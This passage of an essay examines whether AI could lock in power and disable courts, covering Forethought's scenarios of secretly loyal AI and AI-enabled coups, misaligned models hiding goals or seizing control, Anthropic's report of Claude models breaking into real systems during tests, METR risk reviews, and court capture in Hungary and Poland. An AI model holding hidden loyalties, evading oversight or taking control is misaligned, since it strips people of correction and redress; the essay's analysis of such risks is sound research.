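The last claim is that such an institution could prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it. They assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could survive natural disasters by keeping backups across the planet and energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so an AI guard watching one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The main exceptions they allow are alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of the universe's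 usable resources. The claim depends heavily on the assumption of dominance, and a reader could accept the claim while doubting that anyone will ever dominate the world in this way.

No government has ever lasted anything like a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past governments fell to invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favoured other values, and coups or revolts, and that a world government run by AI might face none of these. This is a fair answer to the objection that stability is impossible, though it is unclear how much each cause mattered. On the deaths of leaders, for example, they cite both the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years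 longer if nobody aged.

All three claims are about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues don't say that lock-in is likely, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never revise. They do give one general reason to expect some lock-in eventually, which is that a fixed yearly chance accumulates. A chance of 0.1% a year would add up to 63% over a thousand years but less than 10% over the next century, and the yearly chance may not stay fixed.

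In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of them, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the first people who never die. MacAskill isn't confident that these will happen, and his estimate is a personal judgement.

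In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises an earlier book by MacAskill for mixing up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any departure from its values. In the other, nobody takes over, and decentralised competition makes the "fittest" values the most common. The distinction matters for efforts to stop lock-in through the courts, because only the first process involves a would-be ruler who could be sued.

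### Three measures of reversibility

Short of these extremes, reversibility is a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to undo them and whether anything can replace what was lost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act, even an afternoon of tennis, is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can get the time back. He suggests asking what reversal would cost. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, add that a change is always reversible or irreversible for someone in particular. If a village's fertile soil washes away, the loss is irreversible for the villagers even though the soil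 might recover on a geological timescale.

This work suggests judging how reversible a harm or an arrangement of power is by the resources and time needed to reverse it, and by who can still do so.

Undoing a harm can take money, political effort or lives. Sometimes no amount is enough, because nothing can replace what was lost. As Pols and Romijn put it, the birth of one baby does not make up for the murder of another. One harm can also make later harms harder to undo. For instance, a family that has spent its savings repaying an unlawful debt may be unable to afford a lawyer the next time.

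The time redress takes has to be compared with how fast everything else is changing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a lawsuit as long as Robert Williams's would span at least thirty years' worth of technological progress.

The most important question about an arrangement of power is who can still reverse it. Black citizens in the South could not vote out the officials who kept them from voting. But those officials did not control Congress or the federal courts, and in the 1960s Congress banned literacy tests and the courts struck down poll taxes. Pols and Romijn describe a tipping point at which a community can no longer reverse a change itself, although a national government or an international organisation still could. If one group dominated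 the whole world, there would be no outsider left to help.

None of these measures shows how bad a change is. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions.

### Five test cases

| Case | Cost of reversal | Time it takes | Who can still reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful execution | No price is enough | Never | Nobody |
| Unamendable constitutional clause | Very high political cost | Possibly centuries | Anyone whose consent would lift it, or people who replace the constitution |
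| One-party state that lasts seventy years | High, often including lives | Decades | Party leaders, the public or foreign powers |
| Leaked biometric database | No price can recall every copy | The lifetimes of the people in it | Nobody, though institutions can limit the damage |
| Published model weights | No price can recall every copy | Until the model is obsolete | Nobody, though others can build defences |

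Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for the murder of his baby daughter. Three years later police found that another man in the same house was a serial killer, and the government pardoned Evans in 1966. By then his case had helped persuade Parliament to suspend the death penalty for murder. Evans's death could not be undone, which is a reason for great caution about executions. But the institutions that killed him could still admit the mistake and change the law, so a wrongful execution like his is not evidence of lock-in.

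Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, but each has two senators. Levinson and Sachs doubt that Americans starting afresh would choose this rule, but it would be extremely hard to remove. Other constitutional rules are less secure than they look, because judges can reinterpret them. In 2015 Levinson and Sachs repeated another scholar's observation that Social Security was less likely to disappear than the constitutional right to abortion. Social Security still exists, but the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

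The Soviet Communist Party ruled for about seventy years, so for someone who lived under it from 1920 to 1985, its rule was permanent. It ended partly because its own leaders changed course. Caplan's explanation, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, is that party members lost faith when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Members of a one-party state that covered the whole world would have no freer countries to compare it with. In 1991, Russia passed a law to clear and compensate victims of political repression, more than fifty years after the mass shootings of the late 1930s. The party's hold on power had reinforced itself for decades, but it was not lock-in in the strict sense, because many futures were still possible afterwards.

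In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers stole the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from the US government's personnel office. The victims cannot replace their fingerprints as they could a stolen password. The leak is permanent because one surviving copy is enough to preserve the data, and copying would make an AI institution's values durable for the same reason. Agencies can make the stolen data less useful by no longer relying on fingerprints alone. The harm to privacy may last as long as the people affected, but it does not give anyone permanent power.

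Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published those of its models. Publication is irreversible because a developer can delete the files from its website but cannot delete other people's copies. If the model helps criminals, the harm may go on until better defences exist. But publication may also make a self-reinforcing hold on power less likely, and so help keep other decisions reversible, because it gives more people access to advanced AI. Stead and Hobbs include unequal access to the best models among the ways a small group could gain power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties.

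### When entrenchment keeps correction possible

Bills of rights and independent courts are deliberately hard to change, because an angry or frightened majority may want to silence its critics, and a government losing in court may want to dismiss the judges. Levinson and Sachs explain that entrenchment lets a society commit itself to decisions it might otherwise abandon for short-term reasons. It also gives people stable rules, so they don't have to fight over the basics after every election. But entrenchment also lets past generations constrain living ones, sometimes terribly. The US Constitution entrenched slavery, which took a civil war to end.

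One way to separate good entrenchment from bad is to ask whether a rule protects the structure of government or a particular result. Fixed election dates, for example, set the terms of political competition without deciding who wins. Levinson and Sachs find this distinction only partly convincing, because structures favour some results too. A federal system makes some kinds of redistribution harder, since people and businesses can move to another state. They conclude that some entrenchment is good and some is bad, and that nobody has a reliable theory for telling them apart.

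Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. On this view, an arrangement passes if people who are harmed by it, or who come to disagree with it, still have a realistic way to change it. Free speech, regular elections and independent courts pass because they make other decisions easier to correct. The Southern poll taxes fail because they took the vote from the people most likely to object. Slavery fails even more clearly, since enslaved people had no vote and no lawful way to end it.

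Equal representation in the Senate is harder to judge. It leaves most routes of correction open, since Americans can still vote, speak and sue, but the states that benefit most from the rule can veto its removal. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains a stricter ban, under which no majority, however large, may amend it to abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This limits what voters can do, but mainly by stopping one majority from taking away later majorities' power to choose.

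Whether correction is still possible depends on more than formal rules. Life tenure protects judges who rule against the government, but it would equally protect loyalists if a government filled the courts with them. Safeguards against lock-in need the same scrutiny because they would also have to be hard to change to work. A law that permanently gave one agency control over advanced AI might stop a company from seizing power. But if only that agency could propose changes to the law, people it harmed would have little chance of getting the law corrected.

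## The argument that entrenched power could disable legal remedies

Most arrangements that are hard to change still leave some court able to help the people they harm. Some researchers on catastrophic risk worry about an exception, a hold on power so secure that judges could rule against it and nothing would happen. Their argument has five steps:

1. A judgment binds powerful people only if others carry it out.
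2. Rulers and company executives depend on soldiers, officials and staff, who can refuse to cooperate.
3. AI could do that work under the control of a few people, or of nobody.
4. Whoever held such power could ignore judgments and stop anyone from restoring the courts.
5. Remedies after the event therefore cannot cover this harm.

The claims about judgments and human staff describe how power works today, so anyone can check them against history. Most of the disagreement is about the claims about AI, which are forecasts.

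### Why judgments need other people

Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". In the United States, the people who enforce federal judgments mostly work for the president. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains that judges can order fines and arrests but ultimately rely on law enforcement and federal prosecutors to impose them. By law the US Marshals Service must enforce all federal court orders, but it is part of the Justice Department. The president can also pardon people convicted of criminal contempt, as the law school dean Erwin Chemerinsky told the ABA Journal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch*, judges can hold an official in contempt for violating an injunction, but not for ignoring a declaration that a policy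 is unlawful.

Yet governments usually obey courts without marshals having to force them, perhaps because officials think they ought to or fear that voters would punish them if they didn't. Judges may also have stronger tools than most people assume. David Noll, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (2025) that a marshal's oath overrides an illegal order from the president to ignore a contempt citation. If the marshals still refused to act, a court could appoint its own deputies. Just Security, an online law journal, identifies at least three further legal grounds for appointing someone other than a marshal. A judge can also penalise the government within the lawsuit, as a federal court in Washington has done by entering a default judgment, which in effect means the other side wins.

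These tools make defiance harder to sustain, but they all depend on people to carry them out. A deputy has to get past the prison guards, and a treasury official has to pay what a default judgment awards. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, Southern officials resisted for years, and the Federal Judicial Center notes that presidents sometimes authorised military force to make them comply. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower sent the army to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a high school. The argument requires only that courts rely on clerks, banks and prison governors to follow their orders, which is true even of courts that never need soldiers.

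### How much human refusal matters

Forethought thinks mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways armies and police limit how a government can treat its people. If a government badly mistreats the groups it recruits from, its forces may revolt or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders.

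The possibility that soldiers and officials will refuse orders can restrain a ruler even when refusal is rare. Someone planning to defy a supreme court cannot know in advance which regiment will stay in its barracks, and a few refusals at the wrong moment could ruin the attempt. This protection is hard to measure because it works mainly by discouraging attempts, which leaves little to observe. History does have many examples of obedience. Secret police forces had no trouble finding staff, and most of the people ordered to carry out the mass shootings in the Soviet Union in the 1930s obeyed. If people nearly always obey, replacing them with machines would prevent few actual refusals, but it would also remove the deterrent.

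### How AI could do the work instead

Forethought describes three developments that would weaken this protection. It calls them singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group. This could arise without a plot, because leaders have real authority and AI systems are supposed to follow their instructions. Military AI today follows orders, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. If the AI replaced the operators, it would have to judge whether an order was lawful, and sometimes refuse a commander who insisted that it was. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to give machines that discretion, and sees no easy way to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires.

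An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people would see what went into each new model. Methods of detection will improve too, but Forethought worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models and data. It does not claim that hiding a loyalty must be easier than finding one.

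*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use far better AI than anyone else, for instance to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer systems. They could have this advantage even if the state had automated nothing. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each were as efficient as a human brain.

The usual reply is that new technology spreads slowly through institutions. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives the example of Waymo, which spent more than a decade developing self-driving cars before opening a fully driverless taxi service to the public. Today's AI agents are very capable but much less reliable, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now. Armies have even more reason than taxi companies to avoid unreliable machines.

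Forethought agrees that armed forces will be cautious, but it expects competition between states to push them towards automation, especially in a crisis. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap in reliability to last either. Slow adoption is good evidence that the danger is not immediate, and it gives legislatures and courts more time to respond, but it doesn't show that the danger will never arrive.

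### Defying a court and keeping it powerless

A ruler who wants to ignore one judgment needs loyal forces for perhaps a few days. To stop anyone from restoring the courts, the ruler would need to stay in control for decades, and the argument has much less evidence for control lasting that long. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Most of the rulers these coups brought to power have since lost it through death, elections, revolts or further coups.

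Forethought gives several reasons why an AI-enabled ruler might stay in power longer. The ruler could replace even their closest allies with loyal machines, and so have fewer potential rivals. Strikes, and even the ruler's death, would threaten the regime less, and a country with an extreme lead in AI might dominate every state that could otherwise intervene. Each of these is plausible if AI becomes advanced enough, but together they assume a great deal about a technology that does not exist yet.

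Rival states, competing companies and the AI systems that work for them would also resist, because they would all have something to lose. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had powerful AI. No single company is alone in developing advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the risks from AI agents inside those companies.

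This resistance works only if rivals notice the attempt in time and have AI good enough to oppose it. Forethought thinks the number of leading projects may shrink as costs rise, and that a government might merge them into one for national security. If AI speeds up AI research, the first project to benefit might also pull far ahead. Having several suppliers would be no protection if they had all used one company's AI to build their own systems, because that AI's flaws or hidden loyalties could spread to them all. So the objection is convincing if several independent groups have similarly capable AI, but much less so if one has a clear lead.

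### Whether a remedy could come later

If all this is right, a court could not release the opposition politician in the imaginary case of the robot army, and its award of damages would be worthless. But a court might have stopped the purchase before the robots replaced the soldiers, although standing rules would make such a case hard to bring. A later government might also compensate survivors, as Russia began to do in 1991. Remedies would never come only if the regime's power lasted more or less indefinitely. A regime that lasted a few decades would be enough to support the weaker conclusion that remedies would come too late for most people alive at the time.

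Nobody can estimate from past cases how likely it is that the people controlling AI could use it to disable the courts, because every coup so far has relied on human supporters. Any estimate therefore depends heavily on judgement. If someone judges it 80% likely that AI will be able to replace the people who can refuse to cooperate, and 80% likely that its controllers could then keep the courts powerless, the combined chance is 64%. Estimates of 10% for each would give 1%.

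Measurement of the risk that AI escapes human control is no further along. *Evidence about risk should be transparent (Cotra, 2026)* describes the science of this risk as "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The lack of precedent does not make the danger improbable, but it makes any confident estimate suspect, including a very low one. It is also a reason to watch what people can observe, such as how many soldiers a state has replaced and how many companies are close to the frontier.

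### A head of government

A president or prime minister already has lawful authority over the army, the police and the civil service. If they decide to defy a court, the main obstacle is that people in those bodies may refuse to help. The case for worrying about heads of government therefore depends mostly on the claim that people's refusal seriously limits power.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, defends this claim for the United States. Rozenshtein says the real constraint on presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional. One person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, who may delay an instruction, misread it or never hear about it. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing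 happened.

Rozenshtein thinks AI far short of superhuman could change this. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo and draft regulation against what the president would probably want. They could then apply the president's likely views even to matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels. As an early sign, he cites the Department of Government Efficiency's use of Meta's Llama 2 model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign.

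He adds four ways in which AI could extend what presidents do with this control:

- AI-enabled attacks could make emergencies, and the emergency powers that come with them, almost permanent.
- Automated enforcement could catch every violation of a law, where officials once had to choose which cases to pursue.
- The government could flood public debate with personalised messages, since the First Amendment does not limit its own speech.
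- Military and intelligence systems could act in secret and too fast for Congress or a court to review them.

Suppose a president ordered a single system to find everyone who had overstayed a visa and start proceedings against all of them. Congress set the penalties expecting officials to concentrate on serious cases, so the law would become much harsher without any change to its text. A judge might find nothing unlawful in this. Rozenshtein points out that a system that treats identical violations identically could even satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than human officials do.

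The head of state in Forethought's scenarios gives illegal orders and relies on machines to carry them out. Rozenshtein's president mostly stays within current legal doctrine, so there may be no adverse judgment to ignore. This makes his version more realistic in the near term but less severe, since judges who defer to a president can change their minds. He acknowledges that the Supreme Court ruled against the government over the detention of terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His example of the sorted emails shows that AI can help a government monitor its staff, but not that AI can replace them. An employee under surveillance can still refuse an order, though at a greater risk to their job. *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 ruling on agency heads, has since removed a legal barrier to the kind of control he describes.

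### A frontier developer

A company has no army and no right to command one. If its chief executive defied a court today, the police could arrest him and banks could freeze the company's accounts. So when the argument is applied to a frontier developer, the claim that most needs support is that the company could ever withstand the state.

An AI company would find it easier to replace its own staff than to overcome the police. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026)*, a critic of Anthropic complains that the company's Claude models now "lead" 26% of AI development tasks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as ordinary business. Forethought suggests two general ways a company that no longer needed its engineers might overcome the police. The state might buy AI for its own forces that was secretly loyal to the developer, or the developer might get so far ahead in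 technology and industry that the state could no longer match it. Both are far beyond anything a company can do now, and the first would also require the state's checks to fail.

Secrecy is the part of this scenario that already has some evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. This is a normal commercial motive and no sign of a plot, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But a court or regulator would know even less than METR did. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk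 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Forethought warns that an executive who used AI to seize power might not keep it. If the systems had only pretended to share his goals, they might help him at first and then take control themselves.

### AI systems under nobody's control

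A court can fine a company or jail its directors, but an AI system has no money or liberty to lose. Here the argument depends mainly on the claim that AI could escape everyone's control. To do so, systems would need both the ability to evade human oversight and goals that led them to evade it. Researchers call it *misalignment* when a system's goals differ from those its developers intended.

Some AI systems have already done things that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were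 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are weak evidence that AI systems seek power, since the models were doing the exercise they had been set, but better evidence that developers can lose track of what their systems do. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between treating such events as ordinary security failures and seeing them as a crisis of alignment.

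Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe as low. That was up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include secret loyalties, as low.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its training of the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the methods behind the rating would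 detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

For the argument about courts, this finding is reassuring about 2026 but much less so about later years. Models that are safe because they are not capable enough will not stay safe for that reason if their capabilities grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anyone relying on METR's October judgement therefore needs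 to keep checking whether it still holds, although none of this shows that more capable models will be misaligned or that they could defeat a state.

### Courts that stay open but stop helping

Legal remedies could stop working even if no one defies a court. Kulveit and colleagues describe governments and companies gradually replacing people with AI because it is cheaper, faster or better, without anyone planning to seize power. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would fade. The researchers compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, although it was already one long before it discovered oil.

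Law could change in the same gradual way. AI might first help to draft legislation, then interpret it, and eventually decide cases. Each step could make the system more efficient, but the rules might become too complex for people to follow without a machine's help. For example, a man might lose his disability payment when an AI system applies a regulation that runs to thousands of pages and changes every week. Another AI system might then reject his appeal for reasons that no human lawyer can assess. Even if he had a right to a hearing, the court was open and the government obeyed its rulings, he could not tell whether anyone had wronged him. His claim would fail at the stages of learning of the harm and obtaining the evidence.

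The man could get an AI lawyer. Most people today cannot afford a good lawyer, so cheap legal help might make courts more accessible than they have ever been. Whether an AI lawyer would be enough depends on who built it, whether it could see the government's records, and whether anyone independent could check its advice. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI.

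*Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether society's usual checks would correct the problem. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could support people by sharing out the profits, but citizens would then depend on the state just as it came to depend less on them. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no measurements of how far this has gone, and it leaves open how quickly the change might happen. The argument is hard to test because each step can look like an improvement. But it identifies a danger to legal redress that keeping soldiers human would not prevent. Skorburg, too, worries less about an AI rebellion than about how people will rebuild their work around AI as it becomes reliable.

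### What governments already do with AI

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows six systems that governments have already used through ten stages, from the original idea to current use. It draws on official documents, audits, leaks and press investigations. The paper defines authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur in any country, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they have done anything.

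| System | Where | Purpose | What the study records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Police must log a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague to audit |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion over when to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
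| Lavender | Gaza | Identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Officials combined data on Uyghurs' daily lives and used simple rules to decide on detentions |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Paying fares by face recognition | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

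The researchers found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in the features that enable such practices, although they had expected sharp differences. Large pools of linked data, gaps in regulation and users who ignored safeguards appeared under both kinds of government, in different combinations. None of this required especially advanced AI, so Sania and colleagues regard AI-enabled authoritarianism as a current problem, whereas Forethought's scenarios depend on future systems.

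The study only partly supports the five-step argument. It shows that AI makes coercion easier and oversight weaker. Russia's biometric data law, for example, exempts the security services, so a protester identified by Sfera has little legal basis for a challenge. But people still carried out the arrests in Moscow and the detentions in Xinjiang, and they could in principle have refused. Israel's use of Lavender casts doubt on how much human involvement protects anyone. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that each target meets the requirements of international law, but the press investigation cited in the study found that they mostly checked whether the target was male. A state can lose the benefit of its staff's judgement without replacing them, by giving them too little time to use it.

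Six cases cannot show how common these problems are. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public information in English, many of them already controversial, and did not look for features that might protect people. They did not test whether courts could have stopped any of the systems. SlimmeCheck is the only one that officials are known to have formally shut down. Amsterdam had commissioned bias audits and published pilot results. City officials ended the project after the data showed it did worse than the method it was meant to replace.

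## How courts have fared against governments that resist or capture them

In the robot army case, the judges stay independent but nobody obeys them. Real governments, staffed entirely by people, have mostly escaped control by their courts through less dramatic means. Some have since lost power, so there is a record of how well their successors repaired the courts.

### Ways round a court

A government can *pack* a court by adding seats or removing judges until its allies have a majority. In 2004 supporters of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela's parliament enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 judges to 32 and gave the new seats to allies. A government can also take away a court's jurisdiction, its legal power to hear a type of case. The US Congress did this in 1868 during the appeal of William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor whom the army had arrested over his articles. The Supreme Court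 had already heard the case when Congress repealed the law that allowed the appeal, and the justices accepted that they could no longer decide it.

Governments can also delay by appealing, missing deadlines or carrying out part of an order while the policy continues. Open defiance is riskier, since officials have to choose between obeying the judge and obeying their superiors, and voters may notice. A government that has captured a court doesn't need to delay or defy its orders, and can use the court against its opponents. In March 2017 Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal announced that it would take over the powers of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. It withdrew most of that ruling within days, after protests.

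Capture of a court is harder to prove than defiance of one. When a ruler ignores a judgment, the claimant can point to the judgment as evidence. A captured court hears the claim and rejects it, and an outsider may be unable to tell that ruling from an honest one.

### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in April 2010. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum, so Fidesz could use its own votes to make most of what it did next lawful.

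Hungary's Fidesz government began with the Constitutional Court. In the summer of 2010 parliament scrapped a rule requiring several parties to agree on nominees to the court. When the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on public employees' severance pay that autumn, parliament removed its power to review most tax and budget laws and passed the tax again. In 2011 parliament raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. A new constitution took effect in January 2012 and ended the right of any citizen to challenge a law before the court. By 2013 judges chosen by Fidesz formed a majority, and an amendment that March barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

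Fidesz dealt with the ordinary courts partly by cutting the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 to force out senior ones, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) recounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the change unlawful in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the ousted judges took compensation instead of returning. In 2013, Fidesz lifted the age limit so that five of its preferred Constitutional Court judges could stay.

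András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticised these changes. Parliament reorganised his court under a new name from January 2012, which ended his term three and a half years early. It also required the court's president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. The European Court ruled in his favour in 2016 and awarded him €70,000, but he did not get his job back.

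### Poland from 2015

Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in October 2015, but not one large enough to amend the constitution. It had to rely on ordinary laws and, at first, on ignoring court rulings.

The outgoing parliament had elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, two to seats that were not yet vacant. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament elected five others, and Duda swore in four of them during the night before the Tribunal was due to rule on the matter. The Tribunal held that three of the original five were validly elected, but Duda still did not swear them in. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck down a law that would have slowed its work almost to a halt. Tribunal rulings take legal effect when the government prints them in the official journal, and the government declined to print this one.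 By the end of that year the terms of several older judges had expired and Law and Justice had a majority on the Tribunal.

Two laws of December 2017 dealt with the other courts. One let parliament, instead of other judges, choose the judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates new judges. The second lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of its members. It also created a Disciplinary Chamber, which the government's critics soon saw being used against judges. Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, had let journalists hear him read out a ruling that embarrassed the governing party. In November 2020 the chamber lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could charge him. It also suspended him, and the suspension lasted two years.

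European courts had more success in Poland than in Hungary. In October 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to reinstate the Supreme Court judges while it considered the case, and Poland did so within weeks. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber and, when Poland did not comply, fined it €1 million a day. The European Commission deducted the fine from Poland's EU funding, so it did not need Poland's cooperation to collect. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, but the politically chosen council continued to nominate judges.

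### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), a working paper published in a journal the following year, is the largest study of recoveries. It uses data from the V-Dem Institute, whose index of electoral democracy runs from 0 to 1, and defines an episode of *autocratization* as a sustained fall of at least 0.1 on that index. It counts a reversal, called a U-turn in the published version, when a period of democratization closely follows the decline and is linked to it.

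V-Dem Institute researchers found 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, of which 102 (52%) were U-turns, meaning the decline was reversed. Over the last thirty years the share was 73%. About nine in ten U-turns brought democracy back to its earlier level or above it. The 52% includes declines in countries that were already autocracies. Of the declines that started in democracies, the researchers found that 46% were reversed after a democratic breakdown. According to the European Commission's summary, Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, another 11% stopped short of breakdown, and most reversals came within five years of the start of the decline.

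Other researchers are much more pessimistic. The political scientist Nic Cheeseman told WBAA (2026), an American public radio station, that 90% of democratic recoveries since 1994 had failed to last five years. His team's findings are compatible with those of Nord's team, although *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) observes that the two seem to reach opposite conclusions. Nord's team measured how far democracy had recovered by the end of the upswing, while Cheeseman's asked whether the recovery lasted. A country that recovered and then declined again would therefore count as a success only in Nord's study.

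Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, looked only at gradual erosion of democracy under elected governments, as happened in Hungary and Poland. They found that four of the 25 countries where this has occurred since 1990 had reversed the decline. Their figure is probably the most relevant to court capture, though four cases are too few to support a precise rate. Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, are more hopeful about the long run. In data on 202 countries since 1900, they found that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after adjusting for differences in historical composition.

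None of these studies is specifically about courts. V-Dem's electoral index covers elections, free expression and freedom of association, but has no component for judicial independence, so a country could complete a U-turn while its courts are still captured. The V-Dem Institute lists Poland among the countries that avoided breakdown, yet Poland's courts remain in dispute.

### Undoing the capture

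Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a government that December. His ministers made some repairs that needed no new law, including replacing court presidents and dropping disciplinary cases against judges. In February 2024 the European Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion in EU funds, and in May it closed its formal procedure over the rule of law.

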